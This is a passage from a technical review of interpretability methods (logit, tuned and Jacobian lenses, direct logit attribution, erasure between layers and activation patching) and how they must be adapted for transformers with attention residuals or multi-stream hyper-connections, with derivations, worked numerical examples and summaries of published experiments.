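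$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)).$$

If $J_l$ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the logit lens. The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the use of that word in one context. Because the average includes later tokens, the J-lens can find words that the model is likely to use later, not just the next word.

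The choice of lens matters most for intermediate steps. In the Dallas experiment, the J-lens typically ranked the state among its top five words at the city's token from layer 7 of 34, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. For the final answers to questions that the model solved step by step, the J-lens identified the answer only a layer or two earlier. The two lenses also associate different directions with the same word. According to *MicroLens*, the average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.06 at layer 8 and rose to 0.79 at layer 33.

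Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens's readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and the lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token. Averaging also hides words whose role depends on context. In Gemma, the J-lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from the first layer on, but at layer 4 it ranked the words in antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own tokens.

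### Why an AttnRes input is not a partial sum of the final vector

All the arguments about AttnRes from here to the end of the table below are derivations from the published update rules, not published findings. They cover Full AttnRes first. Let "out" stand for the output step. As shown earlier, the softmax denominators cancel in the normalisation, so up to scale

$$h_{\text{out}} \propto \sum_{i=0}^{L} g_{i\to \text{out}}\, v_i, \qquad h_l \propto \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} g_{i\to l}\, v_i.$$

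The sublayer's input uses the gains of reader $l$, while the final vector uses those of the output step. In general, $h_l$ is a partial sum of the final vector only if the ratio between the two gains,

$$\frac{g_{i\to l}}{g_{i\to \text{out}}} = \exp\big((w_l - w_{\text{out}})\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big),$$

is the same for every source $i$ before $l$. This is true at the start of training, when all pseudo-queries are zero, but training has no reason to keep it true.

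The difference can change the decoded token. Take the three sources used earlier, $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose the vocabulary is "red", with unembedding row $(1,0)$, and "blue", with row $(0,1)$. A sublayer with query $(1,0)$ receives a vector in the direction $(10.945, 3.718)$, which decodes to "red". If the output step has query $(0,1)$, the three sources get gains of 1, 4.113 and 2.718, and their weighted sum is $(4.718, 6.831)$. So if this sublayer and all later ones wrote nothing, the model would predict "blue".

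A series of such readings is also hard to interpret. Neighbouring sublayers have different queries, so a word can disappear between two readings because the second sublayer weights the old sources differently, even if the new output is unrelated to that word. In an ordinary transformer, only a new output can cause such a change.

### What to decode instead

The sublayer's input is still worth decoding because it is the information the sublayer uses. In an ordinary model, decoding one vector shows both this input and the prediction so far, but with AttnRes they require different vectors.

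One can also decode a single source or block sum on its own. Its gain is a positive number, which the normalisation removes, so the result is the same for every reader. The result shows which words the source or sum promotes, but not how much it contributes to the final mix.

Existing software may decode yet another vector without the user noticing. In the Kimi Team's sample code for Block AttnRes, each layer passes on a list of finished block sums and the partial sum of the current block. The standard J-lens code stores each layer's output, according to the model page *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*. An analyst who adapts it by treating the partial sum as the residual stream would get readings that start afresh at every block boundary. The same page warns of a similar mistake. Recording the vector that enters a layer, instead of the one that leaves it, gives a lens with a cosine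 similarity of 0.96 to the published one, and the difference could be mistaken for noise.

The closest counterpart of the logit lens is the output step's own weighted sum, cut off at depth $l$:

$$m_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} g_{i\to \text{out}}\, v_i, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(m_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(m_l)).$$

Like the original logit lens, the cut-off output sum gives the prediction the model would make if sublayer $l$ and all later ones wrote zero vectors, because their terms would vanish from the output step's sum and leave $m_l$. Each successive reading adds one term, and the last is the model's actual prediction. If all the gains are equal, $m_l$ is the ordinary residual stream up to scale, and the method reduces to the logit lens. The method needs only the stored sources and the output step's pseudo-query, with no training or second run of the model.

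Block AttnRes adds a complication when the cut falls inside a block. Because a block's gain depends on its sum, there are two ways to weight an unfinished block:

- With the gain of the *partial sum*, the reading shows what the model would predict if the remaining sublayers wrote nothing.
- With the gain of the *finished block*, $m_l$ is a true part of the final vector, but the gain depends on outputs that the model has not yet computed at that depth.

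This conflict does not arise in an ordinary transformer or with Full AttnRes. For a lens, the partial sum's gain seems the better choice, since a lens is meant to show what the model would predict so far. The two versions agree at block boundaries, so these are the safest depths for comparing readings. In K3, the boundaries come after every twelfth layer up to layer 84 and again at the end.

The cut-off output sum can miss intermediate results that an AttnRes model uses. In an ordinary transformer, an intermediate result such as "Texas" enters the final sum with weight one, so it can appear in the lens until a later layer removes or outweighs it. In an AttnRes model, the output step can give a source almost no weight even if later sublayers rely on it heavily. "Texas" might then never appear in the cut-off readings, although the model uses it to find "Austin". Training also puts less pressure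 on such a source to use the output's format, so decoding it alone may produce nonsense. It is therefore best to look at the sublayer inputs as well.

| Vector to decode | What the reading shows | Does the series end in the model's prediction? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer input | Words favoured by what this sublayer receives | No | Changes with the reader as well as with new outputs |
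| One source | Words favoured by one output | No | No indication of how much the source counts |
| Block sum | Words favoured by a group of layers | No | Covers many outputs at once |
| Cut-off output sum | The prediction if later sublayers wrote nothing | Yes | Can miss results that only later sublayers use |

### Fitted lenses for AttnRes

Both fitted lenses can be adapted too, though this is again a derivation, not a published method. One could fit a tuned lens to each sublayer's input, but that input is only one mixture of the sources, and later sublayers can use others. Covering everything later sublayers can read takes one matrix per stored vector. With K3's stream width of 7,168, each matrix has about 51 million entries, so nine stored vectors would need about 460 million parameters for a single depth. Fitting one matrix to the cut-off output sum needs far fewer parameters but leaves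 out the same intermediate results as before.

The sublayer input is a particularly bad choice for the Jacobian lens. In an ordinary transformer, $h_l$ flows on to every later layer, so the derivative of the output with respect to $h_l$ covers every path from $h_l$ to the output. In an AttnRes model, only sublayer $l$ receives $h_l$, so the derivative would omit the paths from the stored sources to the output that bypass sublayer $l$.

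A full counterpart in Block AttnRes would measure how the final vector responds to each stored vector when all readers before depth $l$ stay fixed. If $J_{n,l}$ is the average derivative for finished block $n$, and $p_l$ is the current partial sum with average derivative $J_{p,l}$, one would decode

$$\sum_n J_{n,l}\, b_n + J_{p,l}\, p_l.$$

The extra matrices take up memory but need few or no extra backward passes (the calculations that produce derivatives), because one pass can give the derivatives with respect to all stored vectors. But the code has to separate the effects of readers before and after depth $l$.

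As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a logit lens or tuned lens for an AttnRes model, but the company Fireworks AI has published a Jacobian lens for Kimi K3. It fitted the lens on 14 short synthetic passages, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original work. Each passage required 7,168 backward evaluations, equal to K3's stream width. One passage took about 5.25 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and the whole fit took roughly 590 GPU-hours.

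In the best of the company's tests, K3 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on something else. When K3 was told to work out $3^2 - 2$, words and digits related to arithmetic appeared in the lens's top ten at 9 of the 10 token positions. When it was told to think about citrus fruit, citrus words appeared at 8 of 10. Neither set appeared in the other condition, and K3 wrote the same sentence in both, so the lens was picking up something specific to the instruction that the output did not reveal.

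Fireworks AI checked 20 word lists, two for each of ten prompts, and every list had at least one word in K3's top ten somewhere. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the company had selected the lists using K3's own readings. When it applied the same lists to Qwen3.5-9B with a separately fitted lens, 19 of the 20 still produced a match, which is better evidence that the lists capture something real.

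Fireworks AI did not report which of K3's vectors the lens used, or compare the results with a plain logit lens. The experiment shows that a Jacobian lens can recover meaningful words from an AttnRes model, but not which vector works best. If the lens used only a partial sum or a sublayer input, a different vector might reveal considerably more.

### One stream or the sum of all streams

In an mHC model, the obvious ways to apply the logit lens are to decode each stream separately or to decode their sum. The mixing rule gives a reason to prefer the sum, by a derivation that no published work seems to contain. Let $A_{\text{out}}$ be the row of weights with which the model combines its streams at the end. The part of the final vector that comes from the state $X_l$ is

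$$A_{\text{out}}\, B_L B_{L-1} \cdots B_l\, X_l.$$

As shown earlier, mixing barely changes the sum of the streams. If the model weights all streams equally at the end, the unweighted sum at depth $l$ is therefore almost exactly a partial sum of the final vector, and decoding it is a true logit lens.

An mHC model never decodes a single stream on its own. If the model weights its streams unequally at the end, an analyst has to include the later mixing matrices, which depend on the text and are known only after the model finishes running. Before using a logit lens on an mHC model, an analyst should therefore check how that model combines its streams ahead of the unembedding.

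An independent researcher trained an ordinary transformer, an mHC model and an mHC-lite model, and compared their logit lens readings. The mHC-lite variant builds each mixing matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which makes it exactly doubly stochastic. The mHC and mHC-lite models each had 781 million parameters and four streams. The researcher applied the lens to single streams and to sums of streams, and measured how often its top prediction was the correct next token.

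| | Ordinary | mHC | mHC-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the lens reached 90% of its final accuracy | 31 | 22 | 35 |
| Accuracy at layer 35 | about 38.2% | about 38.2% | about 38.2% |

The lens's whole probability distribution also came close to the final one earlier in the mHC model (layer 24) than in the ordinary model (layer 34). On an example prompt, most of the mHC model's streams decoded to "floor" at the end, while the mHC-lite model's streams decoded to different words, such as "sofa", "floor" and "end".

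There is only thin evidence that mHC makes predictions readable earlier. The comparison used one model of each kind, and the write-up does not make clear whether the accuracy figures come from one stream or a sum. The mHC-lite result also weakens the case, because mHC-lite differs from mHC only in how it constructs the mixing matrices, yet its predictions became readable later than the ordinary model's. The difference between mHC and mHC-lite could come from that detail or from chance variation between training runs. Even if mHC's predictions are readable earlier, this does not prove that the model computes them earlier, as it might just store its intermediate results in a format closer to the output's.

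The same researcher looked for familiar kinds of attention head. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, showed their usual diagonal stripe in the attention pattern, and removing them had the expected effect. Induction heads and previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one, appeared in earlier layers in the mHC models than in the ordinary model. Heads that detect duplicate tokens appeared in later layers. Some heads in the mHC models seemed to have three or four roles, while none in the ordinary model had more than two.

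Previous-token heads were harder to find. In the mHC model, removing heads and patching paths between layers led to different heads than the ones with the usual attention pattern. The heads found by these causal tests looked like attention sinks, where most tokens attend to the same few positions. The same was mostly true of mHC-lite, although one of its heads looked like a normal previous-token head. A search based on attention patterns alone would have missed most of the heads that the causal tests found.

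The evidence that these are previous-token heads is weaker. The test removed a head and measured how much worse the model predicted one sentence, about Mary and John going to a store. Predicting that sentence takes many abilities, and removing an attention sink might harm almost any prediction. The researcher noted that the tests relied on behaviour and did not examine what the heads' weights copy. A more specific test would change only the preceding token and check whether the head passes the change on.

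Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) also applied a lens to a model that gained its extra streams after its original training. In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, they froze the weights of OLMo-2, an open one-billion-parameter model, and trained only new connections between several streams. The streams started as copies of each other, and the model averaged them after the last layer. When they decoded each stream separately on phrases that the model completed with high confidence, they found no sign of specialisation, although the effects of removing single streams varied with the prompt.

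This agreement is not very surprising. The frozen layers were trained with a single stream, and the team got better results when they turned off mixing between streams. Without mixing, each stream is a running sum of the same outputs with slightly different weights, so they should all decode to similar words. Models that have several streams from the start of training have more freedom to use them for different purposes.

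*Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (2026) describes a different multi-stream design in which no single stream reliably predicted the next token at any layer. The predictions read from each stream nevertheless followed a similar pattern, improving in the early layers, getting much worse in the middle and partly recovering towards the end. Similar curves across streams therefore do not show that any one stream contains the prediction, and a per-stream lens needs a comparison with the combined vector that the model decodes.

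## Attributing an output to layers, heads and features

A lens shows which words a vector favours, but not which layers, heads or features made it favour them. Attribution methods split a result into the contributions from each. The formulas below for AttnRes and mHC are derived from the published update rules and are not published findings, except where a paper is named.

### Shares of a logit

In an ordinary transformer, direct logit attribution gives sublayer $i$ the share $(u \cdot v_i)/s$ of a token's logit, where $u$ is the token's unembedding row and $s$ is the frozen scale of the final normalisation. It can also give each attention head its own share. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied this to a model that places digits in a Sudoku-style grid. Some heads lowered a digit's logit throughout any column that already contained the digit and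 slightly raised that logit in neighbouring columns.

In an AttnRes model, the output step multiplies each source by a depth weight before adding them up, so the logit is

$$\text{logit} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=0}^{L} \alpha_{i\to \text{out}}\,(u \cdot v_i).$$

Each term is one source's share, and the shares again add up exactly. The analyst can use the gains $g_{i\to\text{out}}$ instead of the weights, as long as $s$ is then the scale of the gain-weighted sum. The model already calculates the weights, so no new training or approximation is needed. Leaving out the weights can reverse the result. In the earlier example with three sources and an output query of $(0,1)$, the unweighted products add up to 3 for "red" and 2 for "blue", although the model predicts "blue".

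With Block AttnRes, every sublayer in a block has the weight of its block sum, so Kimi K3's 186 sublayers and its embedding have 187 shares but only nine different weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses Block AttnRes, with 8 sublayers per block, whereas most of K3's blocks have 24.

Some variants need a different coefficient:

- In mHC, it is the product of the write, mixing and read maps between the sublayer and the output. If the model averages its streams at the end, this is close to the average of the weights with which the sublayer wrote to them.
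- With several softmaxes over depth, as in the multi-head version by Luo and colleagues, the analyst has to weight each slice of the vector separately and add the results.
- Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, keep the running sum and add a depth-weighted mixture of outputs to it. An output then enters a reader's input with coefficient $1 + \alpha_{i\to l}$, which is never less than one.

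A source with a large depth weight can still have a small share. If it is orthogonal to $u$, it contributes nothing directly to that logit, whatever its weight. Direct shares also leave out a sublayer's effects through later sublayers, in AttnRes as in an ordinary transformer.

### What happens when a source changes

The shares describe a single run, with the weights held at their values in that run. Gradient-based attribution also requires knowing how a reader's input responds to a small change in a source. In an ordinary transformer, adding a small vector to $v_i$ directly adds the same vector to every later input. In AttnRes, the source is both the value and, after normalisation, the key, so changing it can also change its weight.

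Take one reader and leave its label out, so that $h = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Changing $v_i$ directly affects only its own score $s_i$, but through the softmax this score affects all the weights:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_j(\delta_{ij} - \alpha_i),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Applying the product rule to $h$ while holding the other sources fixed gives

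$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_i I + \sum_j v_j\,\alpha_j(\delta_{ij}-\alpha_i)\,(\nabla s_i)^\top = \alpha_i\Big[I + (v_i - h)(\nabla s_i)^\top\Big].$$

The term with the identity matrix $I$ is the effect on content. The reader receives the change itself, scaled by the source's weight. The other term is the effect on weighting. The gradient $\nabla s_i$ determines how much the change raises or lowers the score, and the mixture moves in the direction $v_i - h$ when source $i$ gains weight, so the effect on weighting always lies along this line.

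The gradient of the score has a simple form. Let $\tilde w$ be the pseudo-query with the learned scale of the key normalisation multiplied in, $d$ the width of the stream and $\hat v_i$ the source scaled to length one. Then

$$\nabla s_i = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\Big(\tilde w - (\tilde w\cdot \hat v_i)\,\hat v_i\Big).$$

This vector is perpendicular to the source, so lengthening a source doesn't change its score. The vector's length is inversely proportional to the source's, because the same change rotates a short vector more than a long one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* points out that the learned scale can reintroduce differences in length between keys, but reports that keeping it improved performance. All the sources a reader compares share the same scale, so a key's length still depends only on its source's direction.

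Changing a source can affect a reader's input more through the weights than through the source's content. Suppose a reader has the query $(2,0)$ and two sources, $(4,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Their weights are 0.696 and 0.304, and the input is $(3.088, 0.304)$. If $(1,1)$ changes to $(1.1, 1)$, the first coordinate of the input falls to 3.060. With frozen weights it would rise to 3.118, so an analyst who froze them would get the sign of the effect wrong. The coordinate falls because the changed source points more towards the query, which raises its weight to 0.324 and lowers the weight of the source with the much larger first coordinate. Normalisation doesn't undo this, since the first coordinate also falls relative to the second, from 10.2 times as large to 9.4 times.

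The formula is also consistent with the earlier result that the softmax denominator drops out. The normalisation after the read cancels small changes along $h$, so the $-h$ term has no effect on what the sublayer computes, and only the change along $v_i$ remains. Raising a source's score therefore amplifies everything in that source, including information unrelated to the part that changed.

### Separating address from content

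Attention over tokens has less of this problem because separate matrices produce the keys and the values, so a model can store the information that attracts attention in directions that the value matrix ignores. *Dual Attention Residuals* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) calls the lack of this separation in AttnRes "address-content coupling". Its design keeps two streams, and each stream's own history is weighted by depth weights computed from the other stream's states.

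The comparison covers several designs with matched parameter counts of about half a billion. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Design | Keys | Values | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnRes | The source | The source | 2.708 |
| AttnRes with a matrix for each value | The source | The transformed source | 2.757 |
| Two streams, each reading only itself | Own stream | Own stream | 2.678 |
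| Two streams with fixed roles | Stream 0 | Stream 1 | 2.690 |
| Two streams with crossed values | Own stream | Other stream | 2.664 |
| Dual Attention Residuals | Other stream | Own stream | 2.653 |

These results don't show that coupling itself does much harm. Adding a second stream while keeping the coupling lowered the loss by 0.030, and crossing the keys lowered it by another 0.025. The fixed-role design separates keys from values completely, but it did worse than the coupled two-stream design. Giving each value its own matrix also separates keys from values, and it did worst of all.

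Crossing the keys would help attribution only partly. Changing a stored state in one stream would no longer change that state's own weight, so the response of that stream's read would be just $\alpha_i I$, but the change would affect the weights in the other stream. Every sublayer also writes its output to both streams, so a change to that output would still reach both a key and a value. Yu and colleagues also note that if each stored state held only one sublayer's output, the two streams would be copies that differ only in scale, so they store at least one whole layer, with its attention and MLP outputs, in each state.

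### Heads and features that share a gain

A source is usually a sum of several parts, $v_i = \sum_k p_k$. A sublayer's output may be a sum over heads, a block sum contains many outputs, and a sparse dictionary can describe either as a sum of features. The source's content splits into the parts $p_k$, but its gain does not, because the gain is the exponential of a score that depends on the direction of the whole sum.

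The practical solution is to freeze the gain at its value in the recorded run. The share of part $k$ is then $\alpha_{i\to\text{out}}(u\cdot p_k)/s$, and the parts' shares add up to the source's share. These shares measure how much each part contributed given the weight the source received, but not how each part affected that weight.

Researchers already make the same compromise in attribution graphs for ordinary models, where they treat the attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants. Such a graph shows, for one prompt, how features contribute to later features and to the output. The features usually come from transcoders, which replace MLPs with more interpretable units. Holding the patterns and scales constant makes the contributions add up, and lets researchers trace a feature's influence through the attention heads as if the heads were fixed linear maps.

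*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that freezing attention patterns makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph linked the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but didn't show why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise linked the letter B to the answer B without showing how the model picked the correct option.

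The team addressed this by explaining the attention scores separately. A score before the softmax is a product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads matched features for names, specifically names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. The method doesn't yet handle competition between tokens well. A head may attend to one token mainly because other tokens scored low, and finding the important negative effects still takes manual inspection.

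The same remedy is simpler for depth weights, because the query is a fixed parameter. The score splits into one term per part instead of one per pair:

$$s_{i\to l} = \sum_k \frac{\tilde w_l \cdot p_k}{\mathrm{rms}(v_i)},$$

where rms is the root mean square of the source's entries. Competition is also less of a problem. With a single softmax followed by normalisation, each source's gain can be explained without reference to the others, although its influence still depends on how large their gains are.

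These terms can still mislead, because they hold the source's length fixed. Suppose one head writes $(1,0)$, another writes $(0,1)$, and the query is $(1,0)$. The formula attributes the whole score of 1 to the first head and nothing to the second. Yet removing the second head's output would raise the gain from 2.72 to 4.11, because that output turns the source away from the query. Recalculating the gain without each part in turn would reveal this influence, but the effects measured this way no longer add up to a total.

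Because the queries are fixed, an analyst can also use the model's weights alone to search for heads whose main function is to make later layers read a source. Frozen-gain attribution would give such a head little credit if its output had no direct effect on the prediction. For a head with output matrix $W_O$, the vector $W_O^\top \tilde w_l$ shows which of the head's results push the source towards or away from reader $l$'s query.

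Attribution graphs that connect only neighbouring layers need a further change for AttnRes. Kamath and colleagues build such graphs, with sparse dictionaries trained on the residual stream at every layer, because the number of paths through successive attention heads between two distant layers grows exponentially with the number of layers. In AttnRes, a later sublayer can read an early source directly, so a dictionary on one layer's input doesn't capture all the information passing that depth. Kamath and colleagues also considered training dictionaries on the attention outputs, which suits Full AttnRes better because those outputs are themselves sources. They preferred the residual stream because attention-output dictionaries accumulated more error across layers, so a version for AttnRes that uses them may have larger errors.

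### Virtual weights with a coefficient

In an ordinary transformer, normalisation multiplies the virtual weights $W_I W_O$ between two sublayers by a number that depends on the text, but for any one reader and token this number is the same for all earlier writers. Their relative strengths are therefore fixed by the model's weights. In AttnRes, the connection is

$$\frac{\alpha_{i\to l}(x)}{s_l(x)}\; W_I W_O,$$

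where $x$ stands for the text up to the token and $s_l(x)$ is the normalisation scale. The matrix $W_I W_O$ still shows which outputs of the writer *could* influence which inputs of the reader. But its strength relative to other connections now depends on the writer, the reader and the text. In DenseFormer, one fixed number for each pair would be enough.

K3 has about 17,000 pairs of an earlier and a later sublayer. It has fewer depth weights, because all outputs in a block sum share one weight at any given reader. Counting the sources available at each read gives roughly a thousand weights per token.

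An analyst can get a general picture by averaging the coefficients over many texts, but should multiply the depth weight by the writer's activity before averaging. Averaging the two separately can suggest a strong connection that the model never uses, if a source gets a high weight only on texts where the relevant feature is inactive.

Even in ordinary transformers, interpreting virtual weights requires data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studied a one-layer transformer without normalisation, so each path was a fixed product of matrices. The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded to about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a next token was for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such interference can arise because many connections share a narrow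 residual stream.

The study measured how much each virtual weight affected the model's predictions on real text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, a unit of prediction error, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The size of a virtual weight poorly predicted whether it helped, so judging connections from the weights alone, which AttnRes prevents, was already unreliable. If researchers have to run the model on a lot of text to find the important connections anyway, recording the depth weights at the same time adds little work.

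### When later layers cancel earlier ones

Attribution can also mislead even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose an early head writes a vector that favours "bottom", and a later head reads this vector and writes its negative. Direct logit attribution gives the early head a large positive share and the later one a large negative share. The shares add up correctly, but the early head's output never had a direct effect on the prediction.

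Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads removing an earlier head's output in a four-layer transformer. A head in the first layer wrote a vector that stayed in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads together removed about 91% of it. To test whether the removal depended on the early head, the team kept its output out of the six heads' value inputs. About 91% of the vector then survived the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

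They then chose four prompts for which the early head appeared to help. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". When they gave the head the activations from unrelated text, its attribution barely changed, which suggests that the head wasn't using the prompt to work out the answer. Four other heads with high attribution lost much of their apparent contribution in the same test, as expected. The case involves only one head in a small model, but it shows that a head's high share of the attribution can be uninformative about how the model chose its answer.

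Larger models have a more widespread form of cancellation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers, each consisting of an attention sublayer and an MLP. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written. This pattern developed during training and did not appear between layers further apart. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer's output oppose it more strongly.

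They suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next one uses context to remove the wrong ones. For the last token of "1,808,202", a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million". They did not test this explanation.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested this in *Closed Gates Leak*, and the results mostly count against it. They replaced a layer's output with other vectors of the same length and measured how strongly the next layer opposed them. In the six models with the clearest cancellation, opposition to a random direction accounted for 55% to 70% of the effect, and opposition to random vectors with the same statistics as the layer's usual outputs accounted for 88% to 102%. The next layer also opposed the helpful and harmful parts of an output about equally. These figures exclude each layer's average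 output and a few unusually large dimensions, which can distort such comparisons.

The cancellation seems to come mainly from a side effect of gated MLPs. The usual gate functions are slightly negative when a neuron's gate is closed, so a neuron that should be off can write back a small negative copy of what it reads. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model while gradually setting these negative values to zero. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers rose from −0.18 to +0.02, while it stayed at −0.17 in a control model. The altered model predicted text somewhat worse, but control models that lost as much performance in other ways kept the cancellation.

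A negative cosine alone is therefore weak evidence that a layer removes specific information. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets negative similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream as a sign that the layer erases features, but some of what it measures could be this general damping. Whatever the cause, a layer's direct share can include a contribution that the next layer partly cancels, so it is safer to consider both layers' shares together and check important results by intervening on the model.

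### Could depth weights make erasure unnecessary?

An ordinary transformer can remove old information from the stream only by subtracting it, whereas an AttnRes reader can give the source of that information a low weight. AttnRes models may therefore need less erasure, which would make their direct attributions more trustworthy. No published study seems to have measured erasure in an AttnRes model.

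The update rule gives some support to the conjecture, because it makes erasure between sources unreliable. Reversing a source's direction reverses the sign of its score. If a later sublayer in a Full AttnRes model writes exactly $-v_i$, a reader that gives $v_i$ a score of $s$ receives, up to scale,

$$e^{s}v_i - e^{-s}v_i = (e^{s}-e^{-s})\,v_i.$$

The source $v_i$ and its negative copy cancel only if the score is zero. At a score of 1, the contribution of $v_i$ falls from 2.72 to 2.35 times the vector, so most of it survives. At a score of −1, it changes from 0.37 to −2.35, so the attempted erasure leaves a strong negative copy. A larger or smaller negative copy could cancel the source for one reader, but not for readers that score it differently. Training should therefore favour other ways to remove old information.

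Erasure may well persist. The gain applies to a whole source, so a reader can't drop one outdated feature while keeping another from the same source. Within a K3 block, outputs are added together, so subtraction works there as before. The damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan found is a property of the MLPs, which AttnRes does not change, so an AttnRes model with gated MLPs could have it too.

Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether the cancellation they found is efficient or a result of architectural constraints. They suggest that a design that reduces the cancellation and also lowers the loss would point to constraints. AttnRes lowers the loss in most comparisons, but its effect on cancellation has not been measured. A good test would train an ordinary model and a Block AttnRes model on the same data and compare the outputs of neighbouring layers in each, using random vectors to subtract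 the general damping. If constraints cause the cancellation, what remains should be weaker across block boundaries than inside blocks, and the ordinary model should show no such difference at the same depths.

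## Patching activations and tracing paths between layers

Attribution describes a single run, and it can give a large share to a head that did not help choose the answer. Activation patching tests such results by copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. In a model with depth mixing, an analyst must decide which vectors to copy and what to do with the depth weights afterwards. Except where a paper is named, the procedures, counts and worked examples for AttnRes and mHC below follow from the published update rules and are not published findings.

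### One prompt patched into another

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and records the model's activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation with its clean value. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation probably matters for the answer. A common score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

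Causal tracing is another name for activation patching, often used for a version that adds random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name instead of replacing the name. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the effect of patching MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but much more weakly with replacement. They recommend replacement because noise may push activations outside the model's normal range.

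Path patching is narrower. Suppose an MLP in layer 10 writes something about Paris at the last token of the landmark's name, and attention in layer 20 passes it on to the word "in". Patching the MLP's output changes what every later sublayer receives. Path patching changes only what layer 20's attention receives directly from that MLP. In an ordinary transformer, the analyst gives that one sublayer the input

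$$h_l + (v_i^{\text{clean}} - v_i),$$

where $v_i$ is the MLP's output in the corrupted run, and leaves the sublayers in between as they were. The formula needs additivity and fixed coefficients, because it assumes that the MLP's output enters the later input with weight one. The extra precision can matter. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, they missed some of the heads that copy the answer, and they concluded that finding the whole circuit also takes path patching and manual inspection.

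### Why one vector is enough in an ordinary transformer

Patching the residual stream at one layer and token replaces everything that earlier sublayers pass forward at that token. Each later sublayer adds its output to the patched vector, so the clean information reaches all later layers. The patch can't change what attention has already moved to other tokens.

If the analyst patches the stream at every token at the same depth, the rest of the run is identical to the clean run, including the model's prediction. This provides a check for any architecture, because a set of vectors is a complete cut through the network only if replacing it at every token reproduces the clean prediction, apart from rounding errors.

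Patching a sublayer's input in an AttnRes model fails this check. The sublayer builds $h_l$ from the stored sources, uses it once and discards it, passing only its output to later layers. Overwriting $h_l$ therefore changes that output, but later layers still receive the corrupted versions of all the earlier sources.

An MLP processes each token separately, so patching its input with the clean value has the same effect as patching its output with the clean value. Patching an attention sublayer's input also changes the keys and values that later tokens use in that sublayer, but later sublayers still read the old sources.

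Suppose the early layers of a model identify the Eiffel Tower and many later sublayers use this information. In an ordinary transformer, patching the stream at the landmark's last token would restore the answer "Paris" over a range of depths, until the information had moved to other tokens. In an AttnRes model, patching one sublayer's input at a time might have almost no effect at any depth. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the information is absent at that token, although the experiment shows only that no single sublayer was decisive.

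Patching only the partial sum of a Block AttnRes model causes a different error, because that sum resets at every block boundary. In K3, a patching effect that rises and falls every 12 layers would be a sign of this mistake.

### Cutting the network at one depth

A complete cut must include every vector that a later sublayer can read at the token. The table shows how many such vectors there are just before the attention sublayer of layer 47, in a model with K3's layout of 12-layer blocks.

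| Design | What to replace | Vectors per token before layer 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The residual stream | 1 |
| Full AttnRes | The embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs | 93 |
| Block AttnRes | The embedding, the finished block sums and the partial sum | 5 |
| mHC with four streams | All streams | 4 |

A cut before sublayer $l$ of a Full AttnRes model requires patching $l$ vectors. In block $n$ of a Block AttnRes model, it requires patching $n+1$ vectors, or $n$ at the start of the block because there is no partial sum yet. In K3, a cut never requires more than nine.

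The corrected procedure is similar for all the designs:

1. Run the clean prompt and record the whole set of vectors at the chosen depth.
2. Run the corrupted prompt to the same depth and overwrite the whole set at the chosen token.
3. Run the remaining layers, letting the model recompute its depth weights, or in mHC its read, write and mixing maps.

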